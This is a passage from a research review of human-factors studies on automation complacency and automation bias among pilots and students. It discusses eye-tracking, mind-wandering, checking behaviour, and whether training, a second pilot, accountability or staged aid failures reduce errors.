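The objection is strong against studies that only count misses, but weaker against the 1993 experiment, in which some participants with a constant routine faced frequent failures. Under the formula, they should have looked often, because each look took little effort with everything on one screen. But participants lost nothing real by missing a malfunction, and no one had told them how many seconds of good tracking a malfunction was worth, so they may have decided that the tracking mattered more. People with changing reliability also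 had a good reason to check more often, since the routine might have just become worse. The difference between 33% and 82% shows that constant reliability reduced monitoring, but not which group was closer to the ideal.

Moray and Inagaki's standard is also hard to apply outside a laboratory. A pilot does not know how often a particular computer fails silently, and nobody can judge how much harm a minute's delay would do without knowing what has gone wrong.

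Dekker and colleagues object to the concept of complacency itself, arguing that researchers use an everyday word as if it were an explanation. An investigator says that a crew missed a failure because it was complacent, and the evidence for complacency is that the crew missed the failure. In their view, such an account cannot be proved wrong and does not help anyone prevent the next accident. It also tends to blame the crew rather than the design of a system that left them with nothing to do.

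Parasuraman responded to both criticisms, most fully in his 2010 review with Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. He accepted that researchers should compare what people check with what they ought to check, and pointed to newer experiments that recorded checking directly. He also argued that complacency is more than a label, because researchers can define it by behaviour and predict when it will occur. For example, it depends on competing tasks and on how consistent the automation is.

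For laboratory studies, this is a good answer to the charge of circularity. Parasuraman and colleagues set the conditions in advance and compared groups, so their result doesn't depend on the word "complacency". But this doesn't justify calling a particular crew complacent after an accident, when there is no comparison group and usually no record of where the crew was looking.

### Where airline pilots look

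Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight that included several events testing how they monitored the automation. Afterwards, they tested how well the pilots understood the automation.

The pilots kept watching their instruments, but they looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active or notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases they saw the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path.

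Preferring speed and altitude to the mode indication is partly sensible, because they show what the aircraft is actually doing. But a wrong mode affects them only after a delay. At Strasbourg, where the crew intended to set a descent angle but set a rate of descent instead, the mode indication showed the mistake before the aircraft had lost any height, while the altimeter could only show the loss of height as it happened.

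The researchers attributed the problem partly to displays that make the automation's behaviour hard to see, and partly to gaps in pilots' understanding of complicated modes. A pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change, which is a different problem from coming to trust a reliable machine too much. The experiment also had no group with simpler automation, so it cannot show that years of reliable service caused the neglect. Pilots may never have got into the habit of reading the mode indications.

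*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 747-400 experiment as evidence that looking at an indication does not ensure awareness or understanding. A pilot can also know something without having looked directly at it, for instance because a colleague mentioned it. The paper therefore recommends additional measures, such as what pilots report and how they move the controls.

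Most such research also follows only one pilot, usually the one flying, although an airliner has two. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, collected eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggested that monitoring may appear inadequate because both pilots monitor in parallel. If they look at the same instruments at the same time, the crew could leave long gaps in monitoring even when each pilot is diligent.

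### What airline pilots think about

A pilot who is looking at the right gauge may be thinking about something else. Casner and Schooler (2014) tried to measure this in *Thoughts in Flight*. Eighteen pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a 747-400 simulator, and every two minutes an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or 3 for anything unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in all.

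The arrival required the aircraft to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. Pilots could leave the descent to the flight management computer, which calculated where to start down, or they could work this out themselves and enter each altitude and speed into the autopilot. For example, descending from 39,000 to 16,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 11.5 minutes. An aircraft covering 300 nautical miles an hour travels about 58 nautical miles in that time, so it has to start down that far before the point.

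| Situation when the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot planning the descent (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer managing the descent (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the required altitude or speed (28 answers) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements (116 answers) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Someone operating the automation's controls (43 answers) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
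| No one operating them (101 answers) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The extra automation did part of what its advocates promised. Pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, but their minds wandered about as often as before. Mind-wandering was more common when the flight was going to plan, and most common when neither pilot was operating the automation.

Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots carefully choose good moments to let their minds wander. This resembles Moray and Inagaki's argument, since a pilot with everything under control can safely monitor less. But an aid's silent failure begins while everything seems to be going to plan, so if pilots relax whenever things seem to be going well, they will be relaxed when it fails.

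The figure for pilots who were missing their targets is uncertain because it rests on only two of 28 answers (7%). Casner and Schooler found a significant shift from immediate to unrelated thoughts when pilots were succeeding. But comparing unrelated thoughts with all others using Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11, even if every answer is treated as independent. The contrast is much clearer between operating the controls, when pilots reported unrelated thoughts in one of 43 answers, and leaving them alone, when they did so in 25 of 101.

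Pilots also chose their own level of automation, and probably chose the computer when they expected an easy descent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the automation from that of the situation. Some pilots may have been embarrassed to admit that their minds had wandered. Casner and Schooler think the experiment almost certainly underestimates mind wandering on real flights, because the task was short and unusually demanding, and the pilots were being observed. They also can't say whether pilots' thoughts about the flight were useful planning or puzzlement over what the automation was doing.

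In the later simulator experiment, Casner's team asked 16 airline pilots about their thoughts in the same way, and this time the pilots' minds wandered more when more of the flying was automated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, about 12% when they moved the controls themselves under the computer's guidance, and about 7% when they flew from the basic instruments alone. The two results are compatible because the automation in the earlier experiment steered the aircraft whichever option the pilot chose, so the pilot always had time to spare.

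### Lost attention and lost skill

A pilot who misses a failure may have been inattentive, or may have noticed something odd and not known what to do about it. Casner's team helped distinguish these explanations by testing 16 pilots on the flying that the automation normally does.

The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with flight management computers. They had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, and most of their errors were slight, although only two said they at least sometimes practised flying without the autopilot and the computer's guidance.

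The pilots found it much harder to navigate without the flight management computer, when they had to tune radio beacons, follow a paper chart and keep track of where they were. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon and set the course, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. But later, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning it, and four did not begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

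The team then disabled the automatic warnings without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument failures. In the first two, the pilot's own instrument was wrong but the others in the cockpit were right. In the third, every airspeed indicator was wrong.

| Number of pilots out of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
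| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or triggered the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed almost every failure without a warning, so a lack of vigilance does little to explain what followed. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who checked one. In the airspeed failure, pilots could not find the correct airspeed by checking other indicators, because none was correct. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

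However, these pilots were flying by hand in a test and knew that someone was watching. They also needed the altimeter to fly, so they had good reason to look at it. The same failure might have gone unnoticed for much longer on a quiet cruise with the autopilot on, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well pilots notice failures on an ordinary day.

Calling the skill "lost" also assumes that the pilots once had it. All 16 said they had trained extensively with radio beacons, and 13 said they had trained extensively with puzzling instrument readings, but the team had no scores from earlier in their careers. An older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) makes the assumption more believable. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and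 their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly, much the same pattern as in the 16 pilots.

Pilots may lose skill partly because they stop paying attention. Airlines expect crews to keep track of what the automation is doing, for instance by making their own rough estimate of where to begin a descent while the computer calculates it. This gives pilots practice on every flight, but they miss it if they daydream. Consistent with this, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

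With 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 for navigation and from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the stall warnings. Something else could also explain the correlations, such as a lack of interest in the job, which might make a pilot both daydream and neglect to practise. To test the idea, researchers would need to follow pilots over several years and see whether those who daydream more lose their skills faster.

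## Do people fail to check the instruments, or check them and ignore them?

People who accept an aid's wrong diagnosis seldom seem to notice that the instruments contradict it. In two experiments in Berlin, nearly half of the participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not looked at every reading they needed, and most of the others had apparently looked without taking in what they saw. This evidence comes from only 29 errors, all by engineering students.

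Researchers call it discounting when someone reads the instruments, sees that they disagree with the aid, and believes the aid anyway. If discounting caused most commission errors, people would favour the aid even with both sources in view, and could say afterwards what the instruments had shown. If people failed to look, they would choose well once they were shown the instrument readings, and a record of their checks would have gaps. Someone who looked without taking anything in would leave a complete record of checks but report the readings incorrectly.

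The explanations call for different remedies. A designer can make gauges more prominent, or require a check before the pilot accepts a diagnosis, but this would do little for a pilot who had already seen the gauges and did not believe them. Skitka thought remedies for discounting would be "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct". A required check might also fail with people who look without taking anything in, since they already perform the check. They might have to do something with the reading, such as enter its value before seeing the diagnosis.

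### Choosing between a computer and a gauge on paper

Skitka tested for discounting with three written scenarios, each given to a different group of students. In the first, based on the emergency in NASA's checklist experiment, 70 students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang, smelling smoke and finding the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before continuing, students had to answer questions about what each source indicated, so they were unlikely to miss the contradiction.

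Each student then made 18 choices, which varied in how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka gives the highest reliability as 99% in some places. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so a group with no overall preference would average zero.

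The second scenario asked 69 students whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and the third asked 61 students whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. None of the groups favoured the computer on average:

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 43% to 56% |
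| Reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 44% to 60% |

The intervals, calculated from Skitka's averages and standard deviations, rule out a large overall preference for either source. In the aircraft scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

Individual students did have preferences. The most common average scores in the aircraft scenario were −0.33 and 0.33, which Skitka takes as evidence that some people systematically prefer gauges and others computers. But these preferences may have mattered only when the two sources were equally reliable, as they were in 6 of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source and broke ties in favour of the computer would score 6/18, or 0.33, while one who broke ties in favour of the gauges would score −0.33. Other patterns of choices could produce the same scores, but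 this one doesn't involve ignoring better evidence.

Personality explained little of people's preference for the computer. Those who favoured it were slightly more closed-minded in the aircraft scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario and fonder of order in the reactor scenario, with correlations of 0.26 or 0.27. Skitka tested about a dozen traits in each scenario and no trait predicted the preference in more than one, so some or all of these correlations could be due to chance.

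### A preference for doing something

In the aircraft scenario, both sources called for an engine shutdown and disagreed only about which engine. In the car and reactor scenarios, one source called for action and the other did not. Half of the students in the car scenario read that the computer had detected a loss of oil pressure and advised them to stop at once, though the gauges looked normal. The other half read that the gauges showed a loss of oil pressure but the computer found nothing wrong. The reactor scenario had the same two versions. An emergency shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could leave thousands of people without electricity for hours.

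In both scenarios, students tended to believe whichever source indicated a need to act. They shut the reactor down in 68% of choices when the computer indicated a shutdown was needed and in 69% when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

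Skitka's students followed the computer 68% of the time when it raised the reactor alarm, but only 31% of the time when it advised leaving the reactor running. The average is just under 50%, which means that students cared about whether a source called for action and hardly at all about whether it was a computer. If Skitka had used only the version in which the computer raised the alarm, this could easily have been mistaken for automation bias, because the computer was no more reliable on average than the gauges.

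Many simulator experiments lack a second version in which the aid and the instruments swap indications. In Skitka's gauge-monitoring experiment, the aid prompted students to press a button, while the gauges generally indicated that they should press nothing or a different button. The false engine fire was also biased towards action, because the message called for a shutdown and the normal indicators called for leaving the engine alone. Some of those pilots might have shut down the engine just as readily if a gauge had indicated a fire and the computer had reported no problem.

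But a preference for action cannot explain all commission errors. Some of the wrong directives told students to press the wrong button for a real event, so following either the aid or the gauges meant pressing a button. The preference also cannot explain omission errors, because people who made them did nothing.

Skitka treats the preference as a bias because it led students to follow the less reliable source. But acting on weaker evidence is sensible if inaction could be much more harmful. Suppose that a reactor is as likely to be overheating as not, and that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating while gauges that are right 90% of the time do not. If their errors are independent, the odds of overheating are

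(0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) = 4/9

or a probability of about 31%. Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring real overheating would be more than 2.25 times as harmful as an unnecessary shutdown, which a release of radioactivity surely would be. If reactors overheat on only one such occasion in 1,000, the harm would have to be about 2,250 times as great. The scenario did not tell students how common overheating was, so their choices cannot show whether they acted too readily.

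### Recording what people checked

The scenarios gave students no chance to overlook a gauge. Skitka inferred that, since people had no general tendency to discount gauges they had read, those in a working simulation must make commission errors by failing to look. But they could also have looked without taking in the reading.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people inspected before they accepted a diagnosis. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When an alarm sounded, they had to identify the fault, order a repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

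Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then stayed visible for 10 seconds, so the computer could log each check. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings, and the most complex required two readings and two control actions. This gave the experiment a standard for how much people ought to check, which Moray and Inagaki had said studies of complacency needed.

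In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for several hours and passed a test on the system. Fourteen then worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed faults, and some versions also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

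Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. The number of errors did not differ significantly between versions of the aid.

Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped part of the necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

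Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who accepted it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had probably not noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. This is plausible, because someone who notices a conflict usually stops to think about it. But a student could also have seen the conflict and dismissed it immediately, and the times alone cannot rule that out.

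### Asking people what they had seen

To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all used the version of the aid that carried out the actions itself. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and the researchers then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Asking at that point avoided much of the uncertainty about the airline pilots' false memories of an engine fire, which the pilots reported only after the flight.

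Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis:

| How the error happened | First experiment (18 errors) | Second experiment (11 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | 7 (39%) | 6 (55%) |
| Looking without seeing | 11 (61%), including any discounting | 4 (36%) |
| Discounting | Not measured separately | 1 (9%) |

The one student who discounted the readings could report that they contradicted the diagnosis but gave no clear reason for accepting it anyway. Of the four who had looked at the readings without taking them in, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, though the log showed that he had opened both.

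The wrong diagnosis would have led a student to expect a standard nitrogen flow. The three students may have paid no attention to the reading and guessed later, or they may have read it carelessly and seen what they expected. The researchers use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for both possibilities. The mistake resembles the pilots' false memories and suggests that such errors can arise within moments, without a long delay before an interview.

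Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a reading that exposes a mistake is easy to remember. But a student who had just chosen to override a reading should also have remembered it, and four of the five who had checked everything did not.

The percentages are imprecise. With one case in 11, the true share of discounting could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. Errors labelled "incomplete checking" were also not necessarily caused by it. In the first experiment, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis and students who rejected it did not differ significantly in how many of the necessary readings they had opened.

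In earlier experiments by Manzey's group, incomplete checking seemed more important. Between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and few of those who did had checked everything. The mix of causes evidently varies, even between similar tasks in the same laboratory.

Effort is one likely reason. While the aid was working correctly in the first experiment, students completed about 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The drop was largest among students whose aid carried out the repair actions for them. They usually opened the readings but skipped the control actions that would have distinguished one fault from another. Over time, students also stopped opening useful but unnecessary readings, which saved effort and left their checks just as conclusive. Counting only the total number of checks would have made this look like growing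 complacency.

### Hypothetical choices and working simulations

The scenarios are good evidence of what people prefer when they have read and understood both sources, but poor evidence of what they do at work. Participants had no second task, nothing depended on their answers, and each question stated how reliable the two sources were. The eighteen questions came in a row and differed mainly in those percentages, so it was fairly obvious that the percentages were supposed to matter. A student who discounted gauges in a busy cockpit might easily have chosen the more reliable source on a questionnaire.

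The Berlin experiments are stronger evidence of how commission errors happen because they recorded behaviour. The students had learned a complicated system, had other things to do, and did not know when the aid would fail. Both sets of studies suggest that discounting is uncommon, and their agreement is more convincing because they have such different weaknesses. Skitka hoped that people would decide well if designers made other information as prominent as the aid's message. The Berlin results cast doubt on that remedy, because 16 of the 29 students who made an error had already opened every reading they needed.

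The proportions might be quite different in a cockpit. The Berlin students were told to check the readings, which may have encouraged them to click on readings without paying attention to them. Cockpit gauges are always visible, so a pilot can ignore them without skipping a step. The life-support task also gave people time to inspect several readings, which a stall near the ground does not.

Pilots may discount evidence more often when it is ambiguous. In the icing simulator, pilots followed wrong messages that the shaking of the aircraft contradicted. They could feel the shaking, so failing to check an instrument cannot explain those errors. But the shaking took skill to interpret, and an uncertain pilot could reasonably give more weight to a clear message. The Berlin readings, by contrast, contradicted the aid unequivocally.

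### One model for complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in a 2010 review that complacency and most automation bias have the same cause, a shift of attention away from the information needed to check the automation. A person who has stopped attending to the raw readings will miss a silent failure (an omission error) or follow a wrong directive (a commission error). How much attention people withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Skitka had similarly concluded from the scenarios that both errors are at root failures of vigilance.

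The model predicts that conditions that make people miss silent failures, such as competing tasks, should also make them accept wrong advice. It also predicts that people can make either error while looking directly at the right instrument, since they can look at it without paying attention to it. The Berlin results fit the second prediction well. Discounting fits the model less easily, because a person who discounts a reading has paid attention to it. Frequent commission errors by people who could accurately report the contradiction would therefore be evidence against an explanation based only on attention.

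Experience with the aid should matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe a process in which each correct diagnosis by the aid builds trust, so people put less effort into checking. Usually nothing bad happens, which rewards them for checking less. A failure reduces trust more than a correct diagnosis builds it, and people check more afterward.

Their second experiment tested this by giving students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Half of the students had also seen the aid fail at the start. Of these, 2 of 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 others. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.049, so the evidence for this difference is only moderate. The record of checks also supports a difference. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared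 with 92% for the others. The students who had seen the failure kept checking at that level even as their trust in the aid recovered, so ratings of trust were a poor guide to how carefully people checked.

The prediction about correct diagnoses failed. Students who had not seen the aid fail trusted it more as it kept working, but they did not become more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Six of 22 accepted it after 5 correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 after 20. This difference is the opposite of what was predicted and could easily be chance. Carelessness may take far longer to develop than this two-hour experiment allowed, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually build up over months and years in real work.

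## Do a second pilot, training, warnings or accountability reduce the errors?

Some training reduces the errors, at least among students, but neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify had a measurable effect. The best-supported training lets people experience the aid's failures, though it seems to protect them only against the type of failure they experienced. Holding people accountable helped students but not airline pilots.

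### Two students instead of one

An airliner has two pilots, who should miss fewer events together than one would alone, so experiments on people working alone may overstate how many errors crews make. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the same gauges, map and joystick task as in her first experiment. This time everyone had the aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives over four trials.

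In each pair, the student acting as pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio calls. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

Earlier psychology gave reasons to expect either result. Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of other people strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make. If so, a colleague would make a watchful student more watchful, but might equally strengthen a habit of waiting for the aid. Research on social loafing predicted that each student would make less effort in a pair.

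Pairs and single students did not differ significantly in either kind of error. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong directives.

The experiment was large enough to rule out the most optimistic view of a second student, which is that they watch as well as the first and independently. If each student alone misses 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), both would miss about 10% (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews in each group and the spread of scores that Skitka gives, the experiment had roughly a 93% chance of detecting a difference that large. It had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a smaller benefit, such as half an event out of six.

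The arithmetic probably accounts for part of this. A student multiplying 47 by 38 is not looking at the gauges, and an abnormal gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if nobody dealt with it. The co-pilot had to look up, notice the pointer and tell the pilot within that time. Airline co-pilots also have other work, so the arithmetic was not unrealistic. But the experiment does not show how much a co-pilot with no other task would help.

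Two people can also watch the same thing at the same time, as Jarvis suggested that Boeing 737 crews do. A second pilot would probably help more if the crew divided the instruments between them, which the students had not been trained to do.

### Telling people to check

In the same experiment, Skitka gave the students one of three kinds of training. She told the first group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and the second that they must check every directive. The third group got the same instruction as the second, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and how to prevent the omission and commission errors, which the training explained. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

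The prompt had no significant effect on either error. Training did not affect omission errors, but the groups differed in how many wrong directives they followed:

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Students had to check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Students had to check and learned about the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The full report to NASA and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) both report that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports a fall in omission errors instead, but this is probably a mistake because the other two sources agree.

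The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the printed statistics suggest. Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 (the variation between groups divided by the variation within them), which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each group had 32 crews, the figures in the table give an F of only about 3.8, with a p-value of about 0.03. The variation between groups is about 12.6, so the printed number may be that variation before it was divided by the variation within groups.

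This matters most for the comparison between the second and third groups, the only one that isolates the effect of learning about the errors, because both groups had to check every directive. Skitka describes the difference as significant, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the table runs from about 0.2 more errors to 1.6 fewer. Learning about the errors may therefore have had no effect beyond that of the order to check.

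The third group's advantage over the first is better supported, at 1.25 fewer errors with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.2, but it combines the effects of the order and the explanation. The order alone was associated with 0.53 fewer errors. That difference is not significant, but its interval includes a benefit of up to 1.4, so it doesn't show that ordering people to verify is useless. The safest reading is that the order and explanation together reduced errors, but it is not known which of them was responsible.

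Even with the full package, students followed 43% of the wrong directives shortly after an experimenter had described this exact mistake to them. An airline would need the lesson to last for months, which the experiment did not test.

The prompt may have failed because it accompanied every directive, right or wrong, and so didn't show which ones needed checking. A student who obeyed it would mostly have confirmed correct messages, and might soon have stopped noticing it. A prompt that appeared only when the aid was more likely to be wrong would be more informative. The icing project's display of the aid's current reliability is a version of this idea.

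Neither the prompt nor the order to check directives could do much about omission errors, because an aid that misses an event issues no directive. The students in the third group had also learned to monitor the gauges when the aid was silent, but they still missed as many events. This is probably because a wrong directive can remind a person of the lesson, while a silent failure looks the same as normal operation. To catch a silent failure, the students had to keep looking at the gauges for the whole trial while steering with a joystick, which takes attention that knowing about the error does not provide.

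### Two professional pilots

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel experiment with professional crews, which Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The crews made omission and commission errors despite having two qualified pilots, and again remembered signs of an engine fire that had not appeared. Neither training about the errors nor prompts to verify had an effect.

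The false memories are perhaps the most discouraging result. One pilot's confident account of what the instruments had shown could persuade the other, even though one might expect two people discussing an emergency to correct each other's mistakes.

Skitka points out that every crew had two people, so the experiment cannot show how much a second pilot helps. Any comparison with single pilots has to use the earlier experiment, in which different pilots flew in different conditions. The second pilot may well have prevented some errors, but the result shows only that a second pilot did not prevent them all.

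The lack of a training effect among pilots is a more serious problem for the student result. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so they may learn little from a talk on the dangers of automation, which is new to students. The training may also have helped pilots slightly, with an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Either way, airlines have no good evidence that a briefing on automation bias would reduce their pilots' errors.

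### Holding people accountable

Accountability means that people expect to have to justify their actions to someone else. Wilkins's thesis on the subject cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced certain biases and led people to think in more complex ways. But most of that research was about dealings between people, and Wilkins found surprisingly little on people working with automation.

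In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. If that feeling caused the errors, holding students accountable should help.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give a person a reason to check the aid. Accountability for something else, such as how quickly a pilot responds, might have the opposite effect, because checking takes time.

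Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same measure with the glass-cockpit pilots who flew the false engine fire, and it had no significant effect on their performance. One explanation is that pilots already feel accountable. An airline pilot answers to a captain, an airline and a regulator, and can lose a licence over a serious mistake, so having to explain a simulated flight to a researcher would add little. Students taking part for course credit start with almost no accountability, so adding some can help them more.

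When the researchers looked again at the pilots' results, they found that pilots who reported feeling strongly and personally accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier and colleagues report the same pattern among students and pilots. The pilots in the two publications are probably the same people, so their results should not count as two separate confirmations.

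This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable. Suppose ten of 20 pilots are careful by temperament and miss 20% of an aid's failures, while the other ten miss 60%. Eight of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only three of the others do. The pilots who feel accountable would then miss about 31% of failures and the rest about 51%, even though feeling accountable had no effect. Making all 20 pilots feel accountable would not reduce their errors.

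The influence could also run in the other direction, since pilots who had just spent a flight checking the automation might readily report feeling responsible for it. The researchers made this comparison only after the planned one had failed, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than if they had chosen the comparison in advance.

The correlation could still reflect a real effect. The instructions might have failed because they did not change how accountable the pilots felt, in which case the experiment did not test the effect of that feeling. To test it, researchers would have to hold pilots accountable strongly enough to change their questionnaire answers, and then count their errors.

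### Letting people see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared telling people that an aid can fail with letting them watch it fail. They used the same simulated spacecraft life-support system as the later Berlin experiments on wrong diagnoses. They trained 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure.

All the students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. Later, the researchers taught them to use the aid, told them it might fail, and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it stayed silent during two of the ten. The researchers asked the students to write down each fault and told them after every 20 minutes how well they had done, so everyone whose aid had failed learned about the failures, including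 any they had missed.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It correctly announced nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 8 of 10 (80%) overlooked this fault, compared with 2 of 11 (18%) of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. The groups were tiny, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009.

The students who had seen failures also opened more readings in the two minutes before each fault, when nothing seemed to be wrong. They opened about 19 a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. This makes it more believable that they caught the silent failure because they were looking for one.

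The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time only 22% of the students in the warning group overlooked it, about the same as in the other group. Experiencing one failure on the job was as effective as the training. The advantage of the training is that the first failure happens in practice rather than in service, where a silent failure might cause an accident.

The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been checking only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The students who had seen the aid miss faults apparently concluded that its alarm was unreliable, but not that its diagnoses were.

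An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the reverse. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the warning system is silent. Wrong diagnoses seem to make people more careful about compliance, and missed alarms seem to make them more careful about reliance.

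The evidence is mixed on whether distrust of one function of an aid spreads to the others. Bahner and colleagues cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which it did. If distrust spreads, one staged failure in training would make people more careful about the whole aid. Otherwise, a training programme has to include a failure of each important function. For an airline, this might mean a false engine warning in one simulator session, a fault that never triggers an alert in another, and a flight management computer that proposes a poor route in a third.

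The result also complicates the idea that omission and commission errors share a single cause. Bahner and colleagues found that students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other, and concluded that the two are independent. With only 23 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. A shared cause could also produce this pattern if people withdraw attention from one function of an aid at a time.

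Later work from the same laboratory supports training in which the aid gives wrong diagnoses. In the 2012 experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail seldom accepted its final wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes an experiment that also varied the length of experience with the aid and whether its failure was the first or the second. The students may well be the same, so this is not clearly additional evidence.

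All of these experiments tested people within hours of the failure they had seen. The 2012 students kept checking carefully, but for a couple of hours at most. A pilot might go back to a simulator only after months of flights on which the aid worked every time, and the effect could have worn off long before then.

Staging the failures in training at least avoids Bainbridge's objection to making a computer fail more often in service. The same objection applies to deliberately varying an aid's reliability. This kept people watching in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, but an airline would have to make a safety device worse to do it.

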